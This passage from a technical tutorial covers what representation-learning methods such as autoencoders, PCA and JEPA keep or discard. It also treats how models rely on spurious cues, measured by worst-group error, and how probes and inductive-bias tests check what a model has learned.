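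Each bit spent on a part cuts the squared error in that part to a quarter. The first bit reduces the background's error from 9 to 2.25, but it would reduce the object's only from 1 to 0.25. The best plan therefore spends everything on the background until its error has fallen to 1, the same as the object's, and then divides further bits equally. Information theory states this as a general rule for independent Gaussian parts. If $D$ is the error allowed per part, a part with variance $v$ gets

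$$\max\Big(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{v}{D}\Big)\ \text{bits.}$$

At $D = 1$, the background gets 1.58 bits and the object gets none. The label is a single bit, so there was enough room to store it exactly. At $D = 0.25$ the budget is 3.58 bits, and the object gets one of them. Even then, the stored value has the same sign as the object only about 83% of the time, because that bit goes towards a small squared error and not towards the sign. (The rule is a theoretical limit. Coders approach it by encoding many images together, which is how a part can get a fraction of a bit.)

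Many models limit the number of values instead of the number of bits. An *autoencoder* has an encoder that compresses the input into a few numbers, the code, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from them. If both are linear, the best code for squared error is the one PCA finds, which keeps the directions with the most variance. A one-number code that mixes background and object at an angle $\theta$ keeps a variance of $9\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta$. This is largest at $\theta=0$, where the code contains only the background. That code keeps 90% of the variance but predicts the label no better than chance, even with more training images.

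Adding a second number to the code fixes this case, because the code can then hold both quantities. But if the background has a hundred directions of variance 9, the code keeps the object last and needs 101 numbers to include it. A code with 100 numbers would keep 99.9% of the variance and still predict the label no better than chance, so a low reconstruction error is not evidence that the code kept the information about the label.

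Variance also depends on units. Multiplying the object by 4 before training raises its variance to 16, so a one-number code would then keep it. This is an easy fix for someone who knows in advance what will matter.

### What image autoencoders learn first

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, looked for the same conflict in photographs. They computed the principal components of the pixels in TinyImagenet, a collection of small photographs. They filtered every training and test image to keep either the components with the most variance or those with the least, and trained a new classifier on each version. The classifier reached 45% test accuracy with the top components, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom components, which explain only 20%.

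The two sets overlap, since their shares add up to more than 100%. The bottom set also contains far more components, because variance in natural images falls off quickly from one component to the next. The result shows that pixel variance is a poor guide to what is useful for recognition, but with sets of such different sizes, it doesn't show that a single low-variance component is more useful than a single high-variance one. The conflict was small for images without a background, and worse for images with one, for finer classes and for higher resolution.

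Balestriero and LeCun also tracked which components autoencoders had learned at each stage of training. The autoencoders learned the high-variance components first and the ones most useful for recognition last, exponentially more slowly. As with the network locating corners in a curve, this happens because the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Rebuilt images can therefore look good long before the code is useful for recognition, and stopping training then gives a poor representation.

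A third experiment tested whether a code lacks useful features because it has no room for them or because the reconstruction loss doesn't favor them. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of identical autoencoders on ten ImageNet classes, and gave one of each pair a second loss for classifying images from the code. The second loss left the reconstruction error practically unchanged on both training and test images. Yet at a given reconstruction error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. The better models were trained with labels, so this is not a fair comparison of methods. But the code clearly had room for the useful features, and the reconstruction loss did not favor keeping them.

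When there are no labels, one can change the autoencoder's reconstruction task. A *masked autoencoder* is trained to fill in hidden patches of an image. In a linear analysis, Balestriero and LeCun found that masking can make reconstruction favour features needed for recognition, but the best mask differs between data sets and masking can also hurt recognition. They also found that adding Gaussian noise of equal strength to every pixel never helps.

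### Predicting representations instead of pixels

A more radical remedy is to stop rebuilding the input. A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022, predicts the representation of something it has not seen, such as the next video frame or a hidden part of an image. For consecutive frames $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$, an encoder $f$ and a predictor $g$, the loss is

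$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|g(f(x_t))-f(x_{t+1})\big\|^2+\lambda\,R\big(f(x_t)\big).$$

The second term keeps the representations of different frames spread out. Without it, the encoder could output the same numbers for every frame, and the prediction would always be perfect. Because the target is itself a representation, the encoder can leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the fluttering of individual leaves, whereas a model that predicts pixels is penalized for every leaf it gets wrong.

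JEPA belongs to a wider family of *joint-embedding* methods, many of which train an encoder to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same image. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, worked out what linear models of each kind keep. In the simplest case, the alterations add independent noise of variance $s$ to a component of variance $v$. When room is short, the two methods keep the components with the highest values of

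$$\frac{v^2}{v+s}\ \ \text{(reconstruction)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{v}{v+s}\ \ \text{(joint embedding)}.$$

If $s$ is the same everywhere, the first formula ranks components by variance alone, which is why Gaussian noise doesn't help an autoencoder. Suppose instead that the alterations disturb only the background in the earlier example. The object scores 1 under both formulas. A one-number reconstruction code switches to the object only when $81/(9+s)$ is below 1, so the noise variance must exceed 72. Joint embedding switches with any amount of noise, because its score depends only on how stable a component is, not on how large it is.

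But if the alterations add noise of variance 1 to both parts, joint embedding gives the background 0.9 and the object 0.5, so it drops the object too. Its advantage depends on someone choosing alterations that disturb the right things. Van Assel and colleagues prove that unlimited data can make up for badly chosen alterations in supervised learning, but not in reconstruction or joint embedding. They recommend reconstruction when the irrelevant features are weak and joint embedding when they are strong.

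Their experiments on corrupted photographs are consistent with this. From the mildest corruption to the most severe, the accuracy of a masked autoencoder fell by an average of 25.1%, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, two joint-embedding methods. The comparison with DINO is fairer because BYOL used a different type of network.

Reconstruction has done better at large scale than these results might suggest. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Pixio, an improved masked autoencoder trained on 2 billion web images. The paper reports that Pixio matched or beat DINOv3, a recent joint-embedding model, at similar training scale on tasks such as depth estimation, 3D reconstruction and robot learning. Pixio combined a harder masking task with a better architecture, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of either. But it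 is evidence against the view that predicting pixels necessarily produces poor representations.

### Is the reconstruction loss to blame?

Potapov, Shcherbakov and Kravchenko (2026), in *Is the reconstruction loss culprit?*, tested the case against reconstruction on a system whose true state they knew. Four hidden numbers, the signal, rotate smoothly over time. Four others, the distractor, drift independently of the signal. At each step, a model receives 20 numbers, each a fixed linear mixture of all eight plus measurement noise, and compresses them into four. Only the distractor's strength varies between runs. To score a model, the researchers fitted a linear map from its four numbers to the true signal and measured the share of the signal's variance that the map explained on later data.

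JEPA had an advantage in the first comparison because it had been trained to predict the next step and the variational autoencoder, a common type that adds randomness to its code, had not. As the distractor grew stronger, JEPA's score stayed high while the autoencoder's fell to about zero. When Potapov and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to predict the next step, its score rose to between 10% and 20%. A random projection of the 20 numbers onto four did better than either autoencoder, so training them to reconstruct their input made their codes keep less of the signal.

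Under heavy noise, the first four principal components scored about as badly as the autoencoder, but components 5 to 8, which held the signal, scored better than JEPA. The distractor had become the larger source of variance, so it filled the first four components, much as the background did in the two-part example. A reconstruction code with eight numbers instead of four would have kept both the distractor and the signal.

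PCA does not show which components are the signal, and choosing components 5 to 8 required already knowing the answer. Potapov and colleagues therefore built an autoencoder with a larger code. The model uses the whole code for reconstruction, but a trainable gate passes only four of its numbers to a next-step predictor. This model matched or outperformed JEPA at most noise levels. It had trouble when the distractor was switched off, because the gate tends to select components that are always zero, which are perfectly predictable.

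The test system is linear and tiny, and scores varied a good deal between runs, so the results can't show which method is better for video or photographs. But they make it much more plausible that the autoencoder failed because it combined reconstruction with too small a code than that it failed for another reason. A larger code, with a way of choosing from it, fixed the failure without giving up reconstruction.

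### When the discarded detail was needed

Dropping unpredictable detail is also risky, because a later task may depend on it. Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, made small images in which a corner patch is randomly on or off at each step, while the background changes predictably. The patch determines which action earns a reward. A linear classifier reading JEPA's representation identified the patch's state correctly only 51% of the time, where chance is 50%. With an autoencoder's representation, it was correct every time.

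When Pendharkar enlarged the representation from 16 numbers to 1,024, the classifier's accuracy only rose from 51% to 56%. A second number was enough in the background example because storing one more component always improves reconstruction, but JEPA gains nothing from storing a coin flip, however much space it has. Adding a second loss for predicting the reward raised accuracy to 100% with reward labels on every step, and to 77% with labels on just 2% of steps.

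JEPA can also keep too much predictable detail. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), the task was to follow a dot moving over a noisy background. JEPA located the dot well when the noise changed at every frame. When the noise stayed fixed throughout each video, JEPA failed, even when trained on a million videos. Reconstruction still worked at most noise levels. An encoder that copies fixed noise predicts the next frame perfectly and gives every video a different representation, so it satisfies both terms of the loss without encoding the dot.

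These results suggest that JEPA judges each feature by how predictable it is. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, argue that it effectively selects whole sets of features. Among the sets $S$ that fit into the representation, an ideally trained JEPA keeps the one whose current values carry the most information about its own next values:

$$S^*=\arg\max_{S}\; I\big(Y_t(S);\,Y_{t+1}(S)\big).$$

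Here $Y_t(S)$ stands for the values of the features in $S$ at time $t$, and $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another.

Suppose a traffic light changes at random, and a cyclist's next move depends only on the light's current colour. Neither the light's colour nor the cyclist's move predicts its own next value, so each alone provides 0 bits of predictive information. Together they provide 1 bit, because the current colour determines the cyclist's next move. JEPA could therefore keep the light even though it is unpredictable. But if JEPA has room for only two such yes-or-no features, two pieces of unchanging scenery would displace both, because they provide 2 bits.

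Levy and colleagues tested this on collages of small photographs with a light that determines, to an adjustable degree, which photograph changes next. The more information the light gave about the photographs, the more accurately they could read its colour from the representation, even though the light's next colour remained random. In Pendharkar's images, the patch helped to predict only the reward, which was not part of JEPA's loss. Both sets of experiments use simple synthetic images, so they support the direction of these effects but give little evidence of their size in natural video.

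Text poses a related problem, because several words often fit the same gap. If a hidden word is equally likely to be "hot" or "cold", the best prediction under squared error is the midpoint between their representations, and the expected loss is a quarter of the squared distance between them. Training can lower that loss by moving the two representations closer together, which blurs the difference in meaning. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that this averaging can end in collapse. For images, *CascadeJEPA* (2026) reports degraded geometric information in the I-JEPA version of the method and suggests that predicting only abstract features may be one cause.

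### Recovering one quantity at a time

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a representation is better when it keeps what its purpose requires, not when it keeps the most information. A representation that is good enough for predicting what happens next may still lack what is needed for choosing actions. A single overall score can't reveal this, so the check has to be specific:

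1. List the quantities that the later task needs, such as an object's position, its orientation and whether a warning light is on. Treat each one separately, because an average can hide one complete failure.
2. Freeze the encoder, and train a small model, called a *probe*, to predict one quantity from the representation. Score it on examples that neither the encoder nor the probe has seen.
3. Train another model to predict the same quantity from the raw input, using the same labelled examples. This model should be flexible enough for the job, since a linear model on pixels will often fail even when the information is there.
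4. Compare both with a trivial guess, such as the most common answer or the average. In the moving-dot experiment, the trivial guess was always the centre of the image.

| From the raw input | From the representation | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The representation kept the quantity |
| Works | Fails | The representation dropped it, or holds it in a form that the probe can't read |
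| Fails | Fails | The input may lack it, or there are too few labels |
| Fails | Works | The representation makes it easier to read |

The result in the last row is possible because the encoder can rearrange the information in the input so that a probe needs fewer labels. It can't add information about the input, since it computes the representation from it.

The second row needs a follow-up with a more flexible probe. Suppose the answer is whether two stored numbers have the same sign. A linear probe would score about 50%, while a small neural network could be right nearly every time. If the flexible probe works, the representation kept the quantity, and the later model only has to be flexible enough to use it. If the flexible probe also fails, it is worth trying more labelled examples before concluding that the quantity is gone.

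Interpreting scores near chance also requires enough test examples. With 1,000 examples of a yes-or-no quantity, the standard error at chance is 1.6 percentage points, so a score of 51% is no evidence that the probe has recovered the quantity. A score of 56% would be evidence that a trace remains, though one too faint for most uses. Even when the score is high, the probe may be using a correlated cue that will fail in use, and a model trained on a new task may not rely on the quantity that the probe finds.

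When a representation has dropped something, the next step is to repeat the test at several representation sizes. In the background example, recovery of the object jumps from chance to perfect once the representation has enough numbers, so making it larger fixes the problem. But in Pendharkar's experiment, recovery barely changed when the size increased 64-fold. A result like that is a reason to change the loss, for instance by adding a few labels for the missing quantity, or to give the later model the raw input alongside the representation.

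After any such change, all the quantities on the list need testing again. When Levy and colleagues added a training loss for reconstructing one photograph in a collage, the representation also came to hold more information about a second photograph that the first helped to predict, and less about two unrelated ones. They ran each setting only once, but the drop in information about the unrelated photographs is what one would expect when the representation's capacity is fixed.

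## Checking for cues that will fail in use

A model can represent the right information and still base its answers on something else. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, cite models for detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays that relied on a shortcut, the chest drains used to treat the condition. The models did poorly on untreated patients, who have no drain and most need the diagnosis.

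Ordinary test error rarely reveals a shortcut, because the test examples usually come from the same source as the training data and contain the same cue. A larger model may rely on the cue less, more or just as much, depending on how it is trained and what it starts from.

### Error by group

Researchers expose a shortcut by dividing the examples into groups by both the true answer and the cue. Waterbirds, a standard test, consists of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The background matches the bird in 4,555 of the 4,795 training images. These images form the *majority groups*. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water are the *minority groups*, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 images.

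A classifier that uses only the background would get 5% of these images wrong, but it would be wrong on every image in the minority groups. The *worst-group error* is the highest error rate in any group, here 100%. Many papers report worst-group accuracy instead, which is 100% minus this error.

### Why spare room can favour the cue

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 cases with yes-or-no answers. A cue gives the right answer in 950 of them. The true feature is noisy and gives the right answer in 900, with its errors spread evenly over the groups. The model has enough parameters to memorise any case that its main rule gets wrong, so it can reach zero training error with either rule.

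| Main rule | Cases to memorise | Average error, same source | Worst-group error | Error if the cue becomes useless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | 50 | 5% | 100% | 50% |
| True feature | 100 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A training method biased towards memorising less will select the cue, and so will someone who chooses between the rules by average test error. Ten times as much data from the same source wouldn't help, because the exceptions would also grow tenfold, to 500 for the cue and 1,000 for the other rule.

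In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) proposed this explanation and proved a version of it for linear models. Their models memorise cases through noise features, as in benign overfitting, and each memorised case adds about the same amount to the sum of squared coefficients. A tendency towards small coefficients in training therefore also limits how many cases the model memorises.

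Their theorem covers models that mix the two rules, but its conditions are extreme. It requires that at most about one training case in 2,000 belong to the minority and that the cue have very little noise. Under these conditions, a model with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds, compared with less than a quarter in a similar setting without noise features.

### Larger models on two image data sets

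Sagawa and colleagues used Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, to test the effect of model size. The CelebA task is to recognise blond hair, the cue is gender, and blond men make up about 1% of the data. The researchers *upweighted* the minority groups, multiplying the loss on their examples so that every group counted equally in training.

| Data set and model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
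|---|---|---|
| CelebA, narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA, wide networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds, 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds, models that fit all examples | 0% | 42.4% at best |

Average test error improved with size on both data sets, so it would have pointed to the wrong model for the minority groups.

The 1,000 cases show why upweighting works only for small models. Once every group has equal weight, the cue is wrong on half of the weighted cases and the true feature is wrong on a tenth, so a model that can't memorise the exceptions does better with the feature. If a model is large enough to memorise them, it can bring the loss on every case close to zero using either the cue or the feature, and the weighted losses stay close to zero too.

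Using a small model does not by itself fix high worst-group error. Without upweighting, that error was above 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds at every model size.

In simulations with 3,000 examples, whether larger models had higher worst-group error depended on the majority groups' share of the data and on how informative the cue was compared with the true feature. When the groups were equally large, or when noise replaced the cue, the largest models had the lowest worst-group error. Small models had lower error only when the majority groups made up a large share of the data and the cue was at least as informative as the true feature.

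#### Discarding majority examples

Discarding majority examples can leave the feature with fewer exceptions than the cue. If 50 of the 950 majority cases remain alongside the 50 minority ones, the cue still has 50 exceptions but the feature has only about 10. The feature has fewer exceptions as soon as fewer than 450 majority cases are left.

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues kept only 3.4% of the training data, with equal numbers from each group. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best upweighted model, and about the same average error (11.1% against 11.3%). Larger models trained on the subset did better than smaller ones on both measures. But plain training on all the data gave an average error of only 4.6%, so protecting the smallest group increased error on the other groups.

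Strong weight decay is an alternative that keeps all the data. It stops a large model from fitting every example, so upweighting takes effect again. But it raised average error, and on CelebA a small model still had the lowest worst-group error.

### When the cue is easier to learn

The count assumes that the two rules are equally easy to learn, which Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. Standard training tends to find simple rules, and this *simplicity bias* can keep a model from using a better but more complicated feature.

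In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) trained networks on artificial inputs of 50 numbers. A single cut-off on the first number separated the two classes with 95% accuracy. On each of the other 49, the classes alternated in seven bands, so a rule using any one of them needed six cut-offs but was always right. The networks relied on the first number alone and scored about 95% on test examples. When the researchers removed that number, the same kinds of network reached 100%, so they had enough parameters and data to learn the better rule.

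The networks learned the easy rule and then memorised most of the training cases it got wrong. A preference for memorising less can't explain this, because the banded numbers leave no exceptions to memorise.

Shah and colleagues tested what a network used by randomising one part of the input across examples and scoring the network again. In one data set, each image showed a handwritten digit above a vehicle, always a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Randomising the vehicles had no effect on the network's predictions, while randomising the digits reduced its accuracy to chance. Yet a network trained on the vehicles alone was right 95.4% of the time. Averaging several networks did not help, because they all relied on the digit.

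These cases are deliberately artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier work used such data because "feature" had no general definition. They define the term and establish the bias for networks with a single hidden layer. Their result doesn't show how extreme the bias is in larger networks trained on natural data.

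### Retraining only the last layer

A model can compute a feature without using it in its answers. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on Waterbirds and then replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained without any minority examples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks could recognise the birds, but they gave the background too much weight.

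The last layer of a classifier computes the score for each answer as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. *Last-layer retraining* replaces this layer with one fitted on a small set containing equal numbers of examples from each group, and keeps the rest of the network fixed. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer on held-out examples, which worked better than reusing examples from the training set.

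| Data set | Cue | Worst-group accuracy before → after | Average accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| CelebA | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence contradict another?) | Words such as "no" and "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| CivilComments (is a comment toxic?) | Mention of a demographic group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

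Average accuracy fell because the cue had been helping on the majority groups.

The benefit of last-layer retraining comes mostly from using a balanced held-out set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, investigated earlier reports that the method helps even when the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set. They found no improvement over ordinary training when the two sets had the same group balance, and large improvements when the held-out set was better balanced.

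The method also needs the feature to be present in the representation. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the digit-and-vehicle experiment, a new last layer could recover the vehicle almost fully if the digit matched it in 99% of training images, but not if it matched in all of them. A few counterexamples in training can therefore make a large difference. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes in their later layers. They significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by retraining on features from all layers.

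### Where larger models helped

Pham and colleagues varied model size under plain training, without upweighting, and found that larger models never did noticeably worse on the worst group. Among networks already trained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made little difference on CelebA. Among networks trained from scratch, larger ones did no better than smaller ones.

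This does not contradict Sagawa and colleagues, who found that larger models did harm when the minority groups were upweighted and small models did well. Under plain training, their small models did badly too, so a larger model could not make the results much worse. Pretraining probably helps because the network starts with features that work across many backgrounds and wordings, though Pham and colleagues did not test why it helps.

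A model can reach higher accuracy on its worst group and still use the cue. In experiments on MultiNLI, *AGRO* (2022) found that model size and pretraining raised both average and worst-group accuracy but left the gap between them unchanged.

#### Vision-language models

Vision-language models match images with descriptions, so they can classify pictures without being trained for the task. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 of these models, with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on ImageNet and worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which has one cue, and UrbanCars, which has two. In UrbanCars, the background and a nearby object, such as a traffic light or a cow, can each conflict with the type of car.

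| | ImageNet, average accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Rank correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Mean change with a larger model, other factors fixed | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

The last row is the best evidence on size, because larger models often also have better training data. It is stronger evidence that size brings no reliable benefit than that larger models do worse. On UrbanCars, the 26 comparisons ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35, with 12 gains and 13 losses. The mean loss of 4.2 points is smaller than its standard error, even if we treat the comparisons as independent, though many share models.

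The amount and quality of training data mattered more consistently. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 79% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54% for an unfiltered set of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to filtering alone, but the models trained on the two sets also differed in design, so filtering may explain only part of it.

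Larger vision-language models that answer questions about images have the same weakness. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 of them on 124 kinds of misleading cue from real images, and the best scored 37.1%. The questions started from errors made by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so the score is weak evidence of how often such cues mislead models in ordinary use. Fine-tuning on synthetic counterexamples raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on kinds of cue not in the fine-tuning data, but reduced overall performance.

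#### Misleading examples in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a bad cue from its prompt. Unlike a shortcut learned in training, this cue disappears with the prompt. *When Context Misleads* (2026) gave models worked examples that suggested a false rule and checked whether they still answered correctly. Greater capability again did not bring more resistance. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, larger ones learned better from ordinary examples but were generally less resistant to misleading ones. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, a much more capable model, scored only 13.56%.

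### A procedure for known cues

1. List cues that could predict the answer in the training data without being a reason for it, such as the hospital, the background, the length of a text or certain words. Train a simple model on each cue alone. If it does much better than chance, the cue is worth testing.
2. Collect or construct examples in which the cue and the truth disagree. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) did this for a language-model agent that could search the web or run code. In training, a pair of answer tags accompanied factual questions, which the agent usually solved by searching. When the researchers added the same tags to a mathematics problem, the agent searched the web although the problem required code.
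3. Report the error and the number of examples for every group, next to the average. With 50 examples and a true error of 20%, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points. If eight such groups are equally difficult, the worst of them will still show an error of about 28% on average. With 400 examples per group, the standard error falls to 2 points.
4. Try last-layer retraining on a balanced held-out set. It is cheap, and it also helps with diagnosis. If the worst group improves a lot, the representation already had the feature.
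5. If retraining the last layer doesn't help, retrain the whole model on rebalanced data. For a model that can fit every training example, discard majority examples, or combine upweighting with strong weight decay. Upweighting alone is reasonable only if the model stays well short of a perfect fit.
6. If the minority groups are too small for that, collect new examples that break the link between cue and answer. In the 1,000-case example, 56 more minority cases would make the true feature the cheaper rule, whereas 9,000 more cases from the original source would not.

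The final comparison needs fresh examples from every group, since the balanced set has now influenced the model. It should also cover the other cues on the list, because a model that relies less on one cue may rely more on another.

*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a model can be less accurate on one group because that group is harder to learn, even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut. More examples of the harder group, or a better representation of it, may then help more than further balancing.

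### When the groups are unknown

Nobody can compute worst-group error directly without group labels, so several methods use the model's mistakes as a substitute for the labels. *Just Train Twice* trains one model, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. In Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, well above plain training. But it used group labels on the validation set to choose its settings, as nearly all such methods do.

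*Automatic feature reweighting* applies the same idea to the last layer. Apart from a correction for class sizes, it weights each held-out example in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the original model gave to the right answer and $\gamma$ is a setting. With $\gamma = 4$, an example with $p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $p = 0.9$. Hill and colleagues found that this method works mainly by making the groups more balanced without identifying them. But mislabelled examples also get a low $p$, so the method can upweight them along with the minority groups.

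Pham and colleagues recommend a larger pretrained model when the groups are unknown. This is a sensible default under plain training, since increasing model size rarely did harm in their experiments, but the vision-language results suggest that a larger model won't reliably protect against several cues at once. Reading a few hundred of the model's most confident errors, preferably from the place where people will use it, can also reveal candidate cues, such as a background, a device or a turn of phrase that many of the errors share. Labelling a candidate cue in even a small test set makes it possible to measure the error by group.

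## Testing the representation on new tasks

A low worst-group error shows that a model performs well on the cues someone thought to test. But its representation may later be used for a new task, and ordinary test scores are a poor predictor of how well it will work there.

### Equal scores from different models

Suppose a linear model predicts a room's temperature from two thermometers that always agree. Its prediction is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and any two weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Because the two inputs are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays at its random starting value.

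A model that starts with weights of 0.3 and −0.1 ends with 0.7 and 0.3, and one that starts with −0.2 and 0.4 ends with 0.2 and 0.8. Neither makes errors on test data from the same room. Suppose the second thermometer then breaks, and its readings vary as much as before but are unrelated to the temperature. If we measure temperature as a deviation from its average, with variance 1, the first model has a mean squared error of 0.18 and the second has 1.28. Always predicting the average temperature would give an error of 1.

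More data from the period when both thermometers worked would not distinguish the two models. Adding a third thermometer would add a third parameter and leave even more freedom in choosing the weights. Slight weight decay brings both models to the same weights, 0.5 and 0.5, with an error of 0.5, but it gives no information about which thermometer will break.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues named this problem *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained groups of networks that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Networks in the same group had nearly equal scores on ordinary test data, but their scores diverged under changed conditions, such as corrupted photographs or eye scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

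Training a model with several random seeds and comparing the results on such data is therefore a useful check. If the results vary widely, this shows that the training data did not determine something important. Similar results are weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because all the trained models may rely on the same bad cue.

### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test of which structure a model relies on. Comparing seeds can show only that models differ. The test examines a model's *inductive bias*, its tendency to prefer some solutions among those that fit the data. If a model has learned some structure, it should rely on that structure when it learns a new task from a few examples.

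One of their test cases is a walker on a line of numbered positions. The walker starts at position 1 and at each step moves right, moves left or stays. A model trains on long sequences of such moves, and the question is whether it has learned to keep track of the position. The *inductive bias probe* has five steps:

1. Postulate a *state*, the quantity that the model should have learned. Here it is the walker's current position.
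2. Generate many small tasks whose answers depend only on the state. For yes-or-no answers, flip a coin for each position. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on each task.
4. Collect every copy's answers to the same new inputs.
5. Take pairs of inputs, and count how often a copy gives both the same answer. Average this separately for pairs in the same state and pairs in different states.

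The last step gives two scores:

$$\text{R-IB}=P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{same state}),\qquad \text{D-IB}=1-P(\text{same answer}\mid\text{different states}).$$

R-IB measures whether the model respects the state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes between states. Suppose there are four inputs. The sequences "right" and "right, stay" end at position 2, while "right, right" and "right, stay, right" end at position 3. Two positions allow four different tasks, and a model might answer as follows:

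| Correct answers | right | right, stay | right, right | right, stay, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 at both positions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 at position 2, 1 at position 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at position 2, 0 at position 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at both positions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two same-state pairs give eight comparisons across the four tasks. The answers match in six, so R-IB is 0.75. The four different-state pairs give 16 comparisons, of which 12 match, so D-IB is 0.25. The model treats "right, stay" as if it ended at position 3, which lowers both scores.

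| How the model answers | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1 | 0.5 |
| As in the example | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| The same for every input | 1 | 0 |
| At random | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both scores are necessary, because a model that gives every input the same answer has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses has the same D-IB as a perfect model. A perfect model's D-IB is only 0.5 here, because two positions get the same coin flip half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model gets.

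Unlike the probes for compressed representations, the inductive bias probe can show that a model doesn't use a quantity when it learns something new, even though that quantity can be read from its representation. It also depends only on which inputs share a state, not on how the representation encodes that state.

The scores depend on the fine-tuning. For a transformer trained on the board game Othello, increasing the number of fine-tuning examples per task from 10 to 500 lowered R-IB from 0.86 to 0.58 and raised D-IB from 0.36 to 0.85. Scores are therefore comparable only between models fine-tuned in the same way. A low score shows that the model does not rely on the postulated state, but does not reveal what it relies on instead.

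### Accurate orbits without a law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to planets. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict where each planet would be next. On new systems, the predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in position. Even 100 steps ahead, the model's squared error was about a thousand times lower than that of a rule that repeats the last known position.

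In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything that happens next, so the researchers used them as the postulated state. Because these quantities are continuous, they measured the distance between two predictions instead of checking whether the predictions were the same. They compared the transformer with an *oracle*, a simple model that receives the true state. After fine-tuning on 100 small tasks, the transformer often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

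They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the gravitational force itself, which is

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

for two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$. For our own solar system, they provided 1% of the true forces, and the predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger experiment with thousands of systems, they used *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that matches a set of numbers, to find the law that the predicted forces followed. On five samples it returned five different formulas, and three of them did not contain the distance at all. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$.

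The test was fair in two respects. A planet's mass barely affects its own orbit, so the trajectory contains little information about it. The researchers therefore added two labelled observations from every test system to the fine-tuning data, which left distance as the only unknown that varied within a system. They also gave the same data to an oracle that copies the forces from the most similar known states, and symbolic regression recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions all five times.

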